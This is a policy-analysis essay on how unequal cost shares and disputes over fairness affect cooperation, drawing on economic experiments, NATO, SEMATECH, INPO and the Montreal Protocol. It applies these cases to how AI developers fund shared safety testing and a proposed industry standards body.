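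Reuben and Riedl estimated from the pattern of punishments which rule the players were enforcing. In groups that fell short of full contributions, richer and poorer players punished in line with the same rule, which was equal amounts when there was a cap and amounts proportional to endowments when there wasn't. Players who benefited to different degrees seemed to disagree. Those who benefited more punished the others as if everyone owed the same, while those who benefited less punished as if the advantaged player owed twice as much. But when Reuben and Riedl included the groups that had reached full contributions, the estimate for players who benefited less moved closer to equal amounts, so the evidence for this disagreement is fairly thin.

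Unequal benefits may be harder to deal with than unequal resources. Everyone can see that one company has twice as many engineers as another, but a developer can always deny that it gains twice as much from safer AI.

### Disagreement when a group must reach a target

Disagreement seems to do more damage when contributions must reach a threshold. Baranski and colleagues had 188 people at New York University play 20 rounds in fixed groups of four that had to raise 60 points. In some groups all the players were alike, and in others two of the four had twice the endowment or received twice the benefit.

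Before playing, each player chose a fair division of the 60 points for another group. At the end, the experimenters applied one randomly chosen division from each group, so the choices affected other people's earnings but not the chooser's own. Nearly all players in equal groups chose 15 points from each person. In unequal groups, most choices followed one of three rules: 15 points from each person; 20 from each advantaged player and 10 from each of the others; or 30 from each advantaged player and nothing from the others. The last rule gives everyone the same final earnings.

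| | Equal groups | Unequal endowments | Unequal benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target, rounds 11 to 20 | 81% | 58% | 62% |
| Reached it again after a success | 93% | 77% | 75% |
| Reached it after a failure | 25% | 31% | 32% |

Unequal groups recovered from failure about as often as equal groups, but they were worse at staying successful. How they divided the contributions helps explain this. Equal groups usually found one of the three fair divisions, while unequal groups often reached the target some other way. When a group of either kind reached the target through a fair division, it used a fair division again in the next round more than 90 percent of the time. Other divisions that raised exactly 60 points were much less stable, even though no player could earn more by changing their contribution alone.

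This is some of the better evidence that people leave an arrangement they consider unfair even when they would earn more by staying. It isn't conclusive, because Baranski and colleagues varied inequality rather than disagreement, and a round number like 15 may be stable just because it is easy to remember. Many players also didn't give what they themselves considered fair. In the first round, 55 percent of players in groups with unequal endowments gave the amount they had called fair for someone in their position, but only 30 percent did in the last ten rounds. A player who gives an unexpected amount may therefore be adapting to the others rather than protesting.

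A developer might likewise spend a year or two paying a share it thought unfair to get a test facility built. The experiment suggests the greater danger comes later, once the facility is running and members start trying to change what they pay.

### When enforcing a rule starts a feud

Players in Reuben and Riedl's game learned how much punishment they had received but not who had assigned it, so they couldn't easily take revenge. Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening (2012), in *Normative conflict and feuds*, let players answer punishment with more punishment. They created a conflict over the right rule by having group members benefit differently from the public good. Punishment was then much more likely to provoke retaliation and start a feud than in groups without such a conflict. According to Reuben and Riedl, unequal groups also earned less, which Nikiforakis and colleagues attributed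 to the players' conflicting expectations.

A player who accepts the rule may see a punishment as deserved, but one who follows a different rule will probably see it as an unprovoked attack. AI developers could rarely punish one another anonymously. A small developer suspended from a joint testing programme for sending too few engineers might retaliate by withholding its incident reports if its managers believed they had sent a fair percentage of their staff.

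Members might do better to negotiate a rule before anyone enforces one. Koch, Nikiforakis and Noussair found that unequal groups were less likely to reach an agreement if their members had been able to punish one another before they could talk. But communication and rewards were less effective when players received unequal returns in an experiment by Lata Gangadharan and co-workers, reviewed in *Inequality and the Allocation of Collective Goods* (Cox and Stoddard, 2023). The players' messages showed that they struggled to choose between the largest total payoff and equal payoffs.

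Cox and Stoddard tested whether a neutral outsider could help. In their game, four players contributed to a common pot and a fifth person, the allocator, decided how to divide its value among them. The allocator couldn't keep any of it but earned more when the pot was larger. Players contributed more with an allocator than with an automatic equal split, but the increase was smaller when they had unequal endowments or productivity.

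Allocators often rewarded players for the percentage of their endowment they gave, so someone who gave all of 5 tokens would receive as much as someone who gave all of 15. An independent manager could use the same method to divide time at a shared test facility. It wouldn't work for published research or a lower risk of disaster, because no one can give members who contributed more a larger share of these.

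### Favouring the rule that suits one's own side

People tend to judge fairness in their own favour. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, reviewed experiments on this bias. In some of them, researchers randomly assigned people the role of plaintiff or defendant before they read about a legal dispute. Babcock and Loewenstein concluded that the bias arises because people weigh information selectively, and that it causes negotiations to fail. Reducing the bias made failure less common. They also found the bias in a field study of pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, so it also occurs outside the laboratory and among experienced negotiators.

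In the experiment by Baranski and colleagues, players chose fair divisions for strangers, and their choices indicate the size of the bias. In groups with unequal endowments, poorer players thought that the two poorer members should pay 22 percent of the total, while richer players put that share at 34 percent. If each side had paid what it considered fair, the poorer players would have covered 22 percent of the cost and the richer players 66 percent, leaving the group 12 percent short. The gap was almost the same when players differed in how much they benefited. Players could not earn more by choosing a division that favoured their own side, so these views were probably sincere.

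This bias could make every member of a safety programme feel that it was paying too much, even if the rule was reasonable. But it explains only part of the disagreement. Baranski and colleagues found that players in the same position disagreed with one another almost as much as players in general did. Similarly, two small developers with similar budgets might not agree on a fair fee.

Negotiators can also choose a principle because it is useful, whether or not they believe in it. Lange and colleagues estimated how much four parties would pay under different rules for dividing the cost of cutting emissions: the European Union, the United States, Russia, and the developing countries together with China. In 2004 they also surveyed 230 people involved in climate policy about which rules each party favoured.

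| Party | Rule that most respondents thought mattered most to it | Fit with estimated costs |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Polluter pays (55%) | Cheapest main rule for it |
| United States | Equal percentage cuts (53%) | Slightly dearer than the cheapest, but the difference was small |
| Developing countries and China | Equal emissions per person (38%) | Cheapest by far |

Respondents also saw Russia as favouring equal percentage cuts, the cheapest rule for it. Many thought that the developing countries and China supported making polluters pay, although this rule would have been expensive for them if it covered only current emissions. It would have been much cheaper for them if it counted emissions since 1860. Even after everyone has accepted the same principle, they can therefore still disagree about what to measure, and so about who should pay.

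The survey measured only what respondents thought the parties wanted, and respondents may have assumed that each government would favour the rule that cost it least. Only 230 of the 1,695 people Lange and colleagues contacted took part.

Lange and colleagues also show, in a mathematical model of bargaining, that a party can gain by supporting a rule that hurts it if the rule hurts a powerful rival more. This requires at least three parties. A middle-sized AI developer might support charging members for risk, even though its own bill would rise, because the market leader's would rise more. Its support would then be weak evidence of what its managers thought was fair.

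### Unequal groups that agree on a split

Unequal groups don't always fail to coordinate. In *Pro-Rich and Progressive*, Corazzini, Cotton and colleagues had 240 people in Italy play an online game for 12 rounds in fixed groups of four. Each group had 220 tokens and eight projects to choose from, but could fund only one because each project needed 132 tokens. In some groups everyone had 55 tokens, and in others the players had 34, 48, 62 and 76.

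Groups with unequal endowments funded a project in 54 percent of rounds, compared with 50 percent for groups with equal endowments. In the more successful unequal groups, a player who had 10 more tokens than another player contributed about 7.7 more.

| Endowment | Average contribution | Share of endowment | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 23.6 | 69% | 10.4 |
| 48 | 30.7 | 64% | 17.3 |
| 62 | 41.4 | 67% | 20.6 |
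| 76 | 56.0 | 74% | 20.0 |

The richest player started with 42 more tokens than the poorest and kept only about 10 more. Corazzini and colleagues call this split highly progressive. But a progressive tax rate rises with income, and the percentages of their tokens that players gave did not differ significantly. The players came closer to giving equal percentages, the rule that Reuben and Riedl's players enforced when the richest could give everything.

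These results appear to contradict those of Baranski and colleagues, whose unequal groups did worse than equal ones. The number of projects may explain the difference. Equal players in the New York experiment had only one obvious solution, 15 points each. Equal players in the Italian experiment still had to choose among several equally good projects, so they had less of an advantage over unequal players.

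The contribution figures come only from groups that succeeded more often than most. In less successful groups, it was less clear that richer players gave more than poorer ones, so the figures show how groups split the cost when they cooperate well. They don't show that the players thought the split was fair. Each player earned more by giving what the others expected than by letting the project fail, and Corazzini and colleagues interpret the contributions as evidence of those expectations rather than of personal preferences. Otten (2023), in *Cooperation in changing groups*, also concludes that unequal groups can cooperate while disagreeing about what each member should do.

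A disagreement about which project to fund was harder to overcome. When players had equal endowments but each preferred a different project, groups succeeded in only 34 percent of rounds. When their endowments also differed, the success rate was 57 percent, and in 96 percent of those successes the group funded the richest player's favourite. A player with 10 more tokens now gave about 8.8 more. The richest player paid the most and got the project they wanted, and the others accepted this because they still did better than if nothing had been funded. A large AI developer might similarly accept the biggest share of a testing programme's costs if it could decide what the programme tested first.

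## Alliances, research consortia and industry bodies with unequal costs

For decades, governments and companies have paid unequal shares of the cost of defence, chip research, reactor inspections and protecting the ozone layer. The sums are far larger than in any laboratory experiment, and the people deciding usually answer to voters, shareholders or customers. But the shares were not assigned at random, and when a member cut its contribution or left, there was nearly always more than one possible reason.

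### Why NATO's largest member pays more

Members of NATO, the military alliance that the United States, Canada and ten European countries founded in 1949, share costs in two ways. Each member decides how much to spend on its own forces and pays for them itself. Members split the much smaller cost of common facilities, such as pipelines and supply depots, by percentages they negotiate.

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) applied Olson's argument about large members to the first arrangement, assuming that one ally's forces also protect the others. Suppose a unit of defence costs 2.5 and a large country values every unit twice as highly as a small one does.

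| Unit of defence | Worth to the large country | Worth to the small country | Worth to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Second | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Third | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Fourth | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Fifth | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Alone, the large country would buy four units of defence and the small one three. In an alliance, each country benefits from what the other buys. Once the large country has bought four units, a fifth is worth only 1 to the small country, so the small country buys none. The large country therefore pays for all the defence, and the alliance has too little of it, because neither country buys a fifth unit even though it would be worth 3 to the two together.

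Olson and Zeckhauser expected a milder imbalance in practice, partly because a government that has already spent heavily on defence has less left to add. They tested the argument on 1964 figures for 14 members. The United States accounted for 60 percent of the members' combined output and 71 percent of their military spending. The rank correlation between the size of a country's economy and the percentage of it spent on defence was 0.49, on a scale where 1 means the two rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated.

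Portugal was the main exception. It had the second-smallest economy but spent the second-highest percentage of it on defense, and it was fighting an independence movement in Angola, which had nothing to do with NATO's purposes. Without Portugal, the correlation rises to 0.73. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded from cases like this that allies that distrust one another may contribute more, because each wants forces for reasons of its own.

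The costs of common facilities fell quite differently. These are the shares of four members in 1960.

| Country | Members' combined income | Military spending | Common facilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 63% | 74% | 37% |
| Germany | 7.9% | 3.7% | 13.8% |
| Belgium | 1.4% | 0.7% | 4.4% |
| Norway | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.2% |

Fixed percentages change what each member gains from another unit. If the large country in the example pays two thirds of every unit and the small country pays one third, the fifth unit costs the large country 1.67 and is worth 2 to it, while it costs the small country 0.83 and is worth 1, so both want it. However, the facilities were in continental Europe and eventually became the property of their host countries, so many of the smaller members had another reason to pay more for them.

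Later data supported the original argument less well. Todd Sandler and co-workers found that the link between an ally's size and its burden weakened from the late 1960s, when NATO began to rely less on nuclear retaliation and more on conventional forces. Nuclear retaliation protects every ally, while conventional forces mostly protect the places where they are stationed. Sandler (1993) reviewed both the original model and a "joint product" model, in which military spending brings national benefits as well as shared ones, in *The Economic Theory of Alliances*.

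Both models explain who pays without assuming a sense of fairness. Olson and Zeckhauser thought that American appeals for "fair" shares would be divisive and would fail, because small countries had good reasons of their own to contribute little. They also thought a large ally had surprisingly little bargaining power, because it values the alliance's forces most and so loses most by carrying out a threat to withhold its own.

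### Complaints about NATO spending

American politicians have complained about low European military spending for most of NATO's history. In 1971 Senator Mike Mansfield proposed halving the number of American troops in Europe, partly because he thought Europeans should do more for themselves. The Senate rejected the proposal.

In 2014, NATO members that spent less than 2 percent of their national output on defence pledged to move towards that level within ten years. Only three members met it at the time. NATO estimates that every member with armed forces met it in 2025. At a summit in The Hague that June, members set a new target of 5 percent by 2035, with 3.5 percent for core defence and 1.5 percent for related spending such as infrastructure. Spain's government said it could meet its military commitments with about 2.1 percent.

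Complaints alone don't explain this rise well. European spending had fallen after the Cold War despite decades of complaints. It began to recover after Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and grew faster after Russia's full invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Poland, which borders both countries, now spends more than 4 percent, while Spain, which is far from Russia, resisted the new target. The 5 percent figure did come from President Trump, but he had also cast doubt on whether he would defend allies that spent too little. Allies that feared losing American protection had a reason to spend more whether or not they thought their old share was unfair.

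NATO's history offers little support for the idea that members who feel overburdened contribute less. The United States complained about its share of the costs for decades but remained the largest contributor.

The United States behaved differently at the United Nations, which bills its members by a formula. Olson and Zeckhauser found that countries with larger economies were more likely to pay their UN bills in full in 1961, but by the 1990s the United States, the largest economy, was withholding part of its payment. The UN was charging it about 31 percent of peacekeeping costs, and in 1994 Congress passed a law that limited payments to 25 percent from October 1995. The unpaid bills grew until the other members agreed in 2000 to lower the American shares. The United States then paid much of what it owed.

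In this case a member state objected to its share, contributed less, and resumed paying when the formula changed. But some members of Congress disliked the UN for other reasons, and withholding money was also an effective way to bargain.

### The chip companies that never joined SEMATECH

Fourteen American semiconductor companies formed SEMATECH in 1987 to improve chip manufacturing after losing much of their market to Japanese competitors. The US government paid almost half of its annual budget of roughly $200 million. Irwin and Klenow (1996) report in *High-tech R&D subsidies* that each member had to contribute 1 percent of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year.

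| Annual chip sales | Dues | Dues as a percentage of sales |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1 million | 2% |
| $100 million | $1 million | 1% |
| $1.5 billion | $15 million | 1% |
| $3 billion | $15 million | 0.5% |

A company with sales of $50 million would thus have paid four times the percentage that a company with $3 billion paid. According to *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office, SEMATECH defended the rule by saying that every member had one vote on the board and equal access to the technology. Companies with equal rights could therefore reasonably face the same minimum, on this view, while the cap protected smaller members' influence by keeping the largest companies from dominating.

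Most of the small companies that would have paid the high percentages never joined. GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992) reports interviews with executives at ten non-member chip makers, most of whom said their companies were too small to afford the minimum. Irwin and Klenow add that small firms such as Cypress Semiconductor said they couldn't spare their best engineers for a year or more at SEMATECH's site in Texas. Small firms might also have had little influence over SEMATECH's research.

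These executives said the dues were too high for their companies, which isn't quite the same as calling the dues unfair. Their companies could also benefit without joining, since SEMATECH helped equipment makers develop machines that any chip company could eventually buy. The GAO auditors weren't sure that lower minimum dues would have persuaded small companies to join.

To discourage companies from waiting to see whether it succeeded, SEMATECH also required late joiners to pay dues for every year since the consortium began. This was fair to the founders, who had taken the early risk, but it made joining more expensive each year. By 1992 the board had agreed in principle to drop the rule but had not yet done so because there was no serious applicant.

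### Why members left SEMATECH

LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced in January 1992 that they were leaving SEMATECH, and Harris Corporation followed a year later. All three had chip sales well above $100 million, so the minimum didn't raise their dues. They paid a higher percentage of their sales than the largest members, whose dues were capped at $15 million. But the complaint that Irwin and Klenow report from all three was about how SEMATECH spent the money.

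SEMATECH originally planned to spend more than 80 percent of its budget internally, largely on an experimental factory where members could develop better manufacturing methods. In 1989 an internal study found that members planned to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. SEMATECH then moved money towards those suppliers to keep them in business. Its spending on projects with equipment makers grew from under $30 million to about $130 million in two years.

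In 1992, GAO auditors asked the original members what they had gained, and the answers fitted the pattern of departures fairly well. Harris and LSI Logic, which had both been more interested in the original plan, said their returns had fallen short of what they expected. Six companies said they were at least breaking even, and two more said they had first done so on an annual basis in 1991. Micron, which had already announced its departure, didn't reply.

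Members were also losing some of their advantage over outsiders. At first they had a year's exclusive right to buy equipment developed with SEMATECH's help. In 1991 SEMATECH reduced this to a right to order and receive the equipment first, because the suppliers needed to sell worldwide, including to Japanese chip makers. The president of the research firm VLSI Research warned that the consortium would have a free-rider problem unless it gave paying members specific competitive benefits.

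The companies could therefore have left because they benefited little, even if they didn't resent the dues. They might still have thought it unfair that the programme had changed after they joined, but they had votes on the board that changed it. Micron's return in 2007 also suggests that it was following its business interests, since it joined only SEMATECH's manufacturing programme, whose goals a spokesperson described to Semiconductor Digest (2007) as "better aligned for our business needs".

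Motorola, a large contributor, made a similar demand in the late 1990s, when it was paying $20 million a year and had 20 staff at the site. Tech Monitor reported that it gave two years' notice that it would leave unless the research priorities moved closer to its own interests. In the Italian experiment, the richest players paid the most and usually got the project they preferred, and Motorola wanted the same in return for its money. An official told Semiconductor Digest that the Korean companies Samsung and LG stayed out of the new international branch only because they were short of money.

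Members' statements about future payments were a poor guide to what they later paid. In 1992, ten of the twelve remaining members told GAO auditors that they wouldn't pay more if the government cut its contribution from $100 million to $80 million. But Flamm and Wang's *SEMATECH Revisited* reports that members paid more than before after federal subsidies ended in 1996. The auditors were writing for the Senate subcommittee that controlled the subsidy, so the companies had good reason to sound unwilling. AI developers may likewise exaggerate their reluctance when someone else could pay.

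### Less research spending without less cooperation

Irwin and Klenow also estimated how SEMATECH affected its members' total research spending. They compared members with other American chip companies from 1970 to 1993, allowing for lasting differences between companies and for conditions in each year. Membership appeared to reduce a company's research spending, including its dues, by 1 to 1.8 percent of sales. Using 1.4 percent, they put the reduction at about $300 million a year.

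Irwin and Klenow think members were mostly avoiding duplicate work rather than free riding. If 14 companies had each planned to spend $1 million testing the same machine, and SEMATECH ran one test for all of them, they would save $13 million in total and learn just as much. Irwin and Klenow asked all current and former members how SEMATECH had affected their research spending, but only five replied. Two said SEMATECH had let them spend less by making research more efficient, and three said it had made no difference to their total spending.

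The estimate is uncertain. The sample included only companies whose main business was semiconductors, which excluded members such as IBM and AT&T and left just six of the original 14 members. Members had also chosen to join, so they may have differed from other companies in ways the comparison did not account for.

Flamm and Wang raise a more basic objection to the interpretation. Companies that jointly commit to research may spend less even when there is no duplication to remove, if little of each company's research would have benefited the others. Shared research can also make a company's own projects more worthwhile. For example, two companies may need the same preliminary work before starting different products. If neither product is profitable enough to justify the full cost of that work, splitting the cost could lead both companies to start projects they would otherwise have abandoned.

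A similar problem would arise in judging AI developers by their safety budgets. If a joint test replaced several identical ones, each developer could spend less on safety while its models were tested just as thoroughly. An outsider who saw only the budgets might conclude that developers were free riding, or that one had cut its spending because it thought the costs were shared unfairly.

### Why nuclear utilities kept paying

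In 1979, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The utilities fund INPO, which sends teams to inspect their plants and compare them with the best in the industry. Even if all utilities paid equal dues, they would carry different burdens, because a badly run plant may have to spend a great deal to fix what inspectors find, while a well-run plant shares its methods with others.

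*Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (Claims Journal, 2010) reports that executives from every American nuclear station took part in the industry's safety program. Industry leaders credited its success to chief executives' involvement and harsh but private reviews, rather than to federal authority or costly penalties. Each utility also had a stake in the others' safety, because another serious accident could have damaged the whole industry.

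Insurance made that stake more direct. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own liability cover, the operators of all the other reactors must help to pay. The nuclear power commentator Devanney argues that this made the plants each other's insurers, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If he is right, plants had little real choice about joining. The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) describes the industry's own insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, as one of the bodies that work alongside INPO.

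The government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), also backed the private inspectors. In 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. Its criticism of the company's management helped to force out senior executives only after the closure. The two bodies remain close and together prepared NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

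Members may also have gained more than they paid. Claims Journal reports that American reactors ran about 60 percent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 percent by the late 2000s. In E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, Place said that costs fall when plants help one another improve. But he works for INPO, and better equipment and management could have raised operating time without INPO.

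Utilities also differed from AI developers in that most were regional monopolies when they founded INPO and could pass reasonable costs on to their customers. A utility that spent more on safety than another didn't lose customers to it. The case shows that companies will keep paying for strict inspections under these conditions, but it provides little evidence of how they would respond to a share of the costs that they thought unfair.

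### Paying poorer countries to protect the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed countries to reducing their use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, many of them refrigerants. China and India stayed out at first. Rich countries had caused most of the damage, and poorer ones objected to paying for a solution while they were still trying to industrialise.

In 1990 the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. Richer countries contribute according to the UN's scale of assessments, which depends mainly on national income. Poorer countries don't have to contribute, and the fund covers their agreed "incremental costs". For example, it might pay for the new equipment that a refrigerator factory needs to stop using a banned chemical, but not for the rest of the factory. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, and every UN member eventually joined.

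The fund met the objection that the burden was unfair and also removed much of the burden, so it is unclear from the timing which mattered more. Countries also had other reasons to join. The protocol restricted trade in the banned chemicals with non-members and gave poorer members ten extra years to meet its limits. Offering some countries the same sum but calling it ordinary aid, rather than something rich countries owed, would have better tested whether fairness mattered.

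Contributors also worried about fairness. The United States initially opposed a new fund, partly because it might become a precedent for much larger payments over climate change. It agreed after negotiators added a statement that the fund would not prejudice future arrangements. In the 1990s Russia and several other former communist countries fell far behind on their contributions, but the collapse of their economies is enough to explain this.

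### Groups and professionals as decision-makers

Boards, cabinets and committees made most of these decisions, and they may not react to unfairness as individual students do. Gary Bornstein and Ilan Yaniv tested this in 1998 by having groups of three play the ultimatum game against each other. Groups offered less than individuals did and were willing to accept less. A board might therefore accept a poor share of a profitable programme when an individual would reject it. However, the groups in the study were made up of students, who did not have to answer to shareholders as a company board does.

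Experienced executives also care about how others treat them. In a 2004 study, Ernst Fehr and John List had chief executives in Costa Rica and students play a game in which one player sends money to another, who can return some of it. The executives sent more and returned more than the students did. Both groups returned less when the sender threatened to fine them for returning too little, and returned most when the sender could have threatened a fine but chose not to. But the executives were playing with their own winnings and might have been less generous with their companies' money.

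This and the bias that Babcock and Loewenstein found among professional pay negotiators suggest that experience doesn't remove concerns about fairness. Making decisions as a group may weaken these concerns, especially when refusing an unfair share would be expensive.

Of these cases, unfairness best explains the United States' unpaid bills at the United Nations, and it probably contributed to China and India's early refusal to join the Montreal Protocol. In both cases, countries objected to who paid, and they participated more after the rule changed. Low benefits and changed interests better explain why companies left SEMATECH. Lower dues might have kept Harris or LSI Logic a little longer, but they wouldn't have given either company the research it joined for.

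## What AI developers have paid, promised and refused

AI developers have set up some of the same kinds of bodies as the chip makers and nuclear utilities, but they have pooled little money and made most of their larger promises individually. When developers resisted shared arrangements in 2026, their leaders mostly talked about falling behind rivals, who would write the rules, or whether the danger was real. None of the best-known objections was mainly that a company's own share of the cost was too large, perhaps partly because they have rarely been asked to pay one. This account relies on public statements, signatures and news reports, which are good evidence of what developers did but weaker evidence of why.

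### Who pays at present

The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit, is the industry's main body for shared safety work. It promotes good practice, supports research and helps companies and governments exchange information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. According to the Forum's *Our purpose*, the founders were to settle its charter, governance and funding, so later members joined under terms the founders had set.

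In October 2023 the founders and several philanthropists also started an AI Safety Fund for outside researchers, with a little over $10 million. If the four companies had split $10 million equally, each would have paid $2.5 million, or roughly 0.001 percent of Microsoft's revenue that year and a much larger percentage of Anthropic's. The companies' actual shares were smaller because the philanthropists gave part of the money. The fund is therefore a poor test of whether unfair shares drive developers away, because a company could think its share unfair and still pay it because the amount was so small.

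Much outside testing is done without a common fund. METR, a nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do, has refused payment from OpenAI for its evaluations and relies mainly on donations, though developers give it access to their models. This protects its independence, but donors end up paying for work that benefits developers. Paying an evaluator more might not earn a developer more trust. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) complained that the companies' external reviewers weren't truly independent.

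Brundage (2026) warns that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. Rival developers are outsiders too, so they have difficulty comparing their safety burdens.

Testing a model can be cheap. In 2025 Sayash Kapoor and co-workers ran nine models on nine automated benchmarks for about $40,000, although these benchmarks measured performance on ordinary tasks. Safety tests in which specialists spend weeks looking for dangerous behaviour cost more, and the developer has to supply engineers as well as access. Delaying a release may cost even more. If a company earns $1 billion a month and a new model would raise that by 5 percent, a month's delay costs it $50 million, more than a thousand times what Kapoor's team spent.

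Legislators have also begun to assign costs. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, places its most extensive disclosure duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois's SB 315 also imposes duties above a revenue threshold. California's threshold includes the revenue of affiliated companies, so Google's advertising income counts toward it.

A revenue threshold can impose very different costs on similar companies. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a developer with revenue of $490 million pays nothing, one with $510 million pays about 1 percent of its revenue, and one with $50 billion pays 0.01 percent. The company just above the threshold has the best reason to complain, much like the small chip makers that faced SEMATECH's minimum dues.

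### A standards body that the industry would fund

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body that would test the most capable models before their release. He thought the body would need substantial funding, most of it probably from the industry, to hire good staff and pay for computing power. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under a government agency's supervision.

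FINRA charges its members partly by revenue and partly by number of registered staff. Hassabis didn't propose a formula for AI, and the choice would substantially affect what each developer pays. Suppose the body spends $200 million a year and has three members. A earns 60 percent of their combined revenue, B 30 percent and C 10 percent. But A submits only two models a year for testing, while B and C submit four each.

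| Cost-sharing rule | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| By revenue | $120 million | $60 million | $20 million |
| By models submitted | $40 million | $80 million | $80 million |
| Half by each | $80 million | $70 million | $50 million |

C's managers could defend the first rule by pointing to what each company can afford. A's managers could reply that C causes 40 percent of the work.

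Relying on members' money also gives the largest payer influence. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) recounts complaints that FINRA is too lenient with the brokers that fund it. A former FINRA head of enforcement has said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. If A paid $120 million of the $200 million, its departure could cripple an AI standards body, and the staff who tested A's models would know that. FINRA has some protection from this threat because most American brokers that deal with the public must belong to it.

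Hassabis wanted participation to be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved effective, developers would be able to release a frontier model in the United States only if it passed them, which would make free riding much harder. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Kahn's readers that he understood the practical case for a voluntary start but wanted a clear plan for making the system compulsory.

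Under the proposal, the system would cover only developers with a model that scored high enough on a set of benchmarks. It would apply in any country, and to developers that let others download their models. A small laboratory with one high-scoring model would face the same tests as Google, while a rich company with mediocre models would face none. A developer near the threshold might release a slightly weaker model to avoid testing.

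Developers would share their models up to 30 days before release. If they all waited equally long, their relative positions wouldn't change. But if developer A were 20 days ahead of developer B and only A joined, a 30-day wait would let B release 10 days before A. A would lose less if it had already planned to spend part of that month on its own tests. But even short delays can matter. In the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026), David Robinson, a former leader on OpenAI's safety team, described the gap between generations of models as a matter of weeks.

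Developers had a reason to want common rules regardless of how much their rivals contributed. In June 2026 an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. OpenAI then agreed to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to customers the government had vetted. Hassabis told Axios the episode was "a bit of a wake-up call" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*). A developer might accept more than its fair share of a standards body's costs if it expected the government to treat it worse otherwise.

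The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), but they differed on who should be in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a government agency, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block unsafe models.

By September the three companies were working on their own standards body, OpenAI confirmed in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that they first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. That account relies on unnamed people who spoke to The Information for *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group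 Takes Shape*. The companies then decided to go ahead without the government and hoped to open the body by early 2027.

The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Its founders hadn't explained what it could do to a company that ignored the standards. As of 4 December 2026, established news outlets don't appear to have reported a launch, a budget or any members beyond the three founders. Developers have no share of the costs to pay or refuse until the authority has a budget and a way to divide it.

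Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, proposed that competing developers test one another's models before release, according to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). This arrangement needs no common budget, but it could also divide the work unevenly. For example, four developers might each test every model that the other three release. If one released six models a year and the others released two each, the developer with the most releases would test only six models, while each of the others would test ten.

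### Pauses, evaluators and disclosures

Developers and their suppliers objected to several things in 2026. The table sorts four prominent cases by the reason they gave.

| Decision or objection | Reason given in public | Type of reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic made pausing depend on its lead over competitors | Less careful developers would set the pace if it paused alone | Competitive loss |
| Cohere's chief executive attacked the large developers' plans | A few dominant companies would write the rules for everyone | Exclusion from rule-making |
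| Meta's chief executive rejected the call for a coordinated slowdown | Developers already have good reasons to be careful | Doubt that coordination is necessary |
| Nvidia's chief executive rejected warnings of catastrophe | The warnings have no scientific basis | Doubt about the risk |

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the company's February 2026 policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic gave both safety and business reasons for the change, but both depended on its position in the race. The policy resembles Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a leading firm holds back only while it is ahead.

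The February condition suggests that Anthropic was more concerned about keeping its lead than about sharing the burden fairly, because it tied a pause to how far behind rivals were. Managers who resented carrying the burden alone would probably have tied a pause to what rivals contributed. If Anthropic's nearest competitor were two years behind and spent nothing on safety, the condition would still allow a pause, but a company that cared mainly about fair shares would object to one.

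In September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow development. He also proposed giving outside evaluators permanent access to check developers' safety measures. Anthropic pledged to give evaluators this access, and OpenAI said it would match the pledge.

This looks like conditional cooperation, with one company offering to contribute and another following. The companies may also have been competing for reputation, since a rival that refused to admit evaluators would have seemed to have something to hide. Politicians were demanding action, which gave both companies a reason to promise something regardless of what the other did. A pledge also requires little of a company until the evaluators arrive and need access to models and staff.

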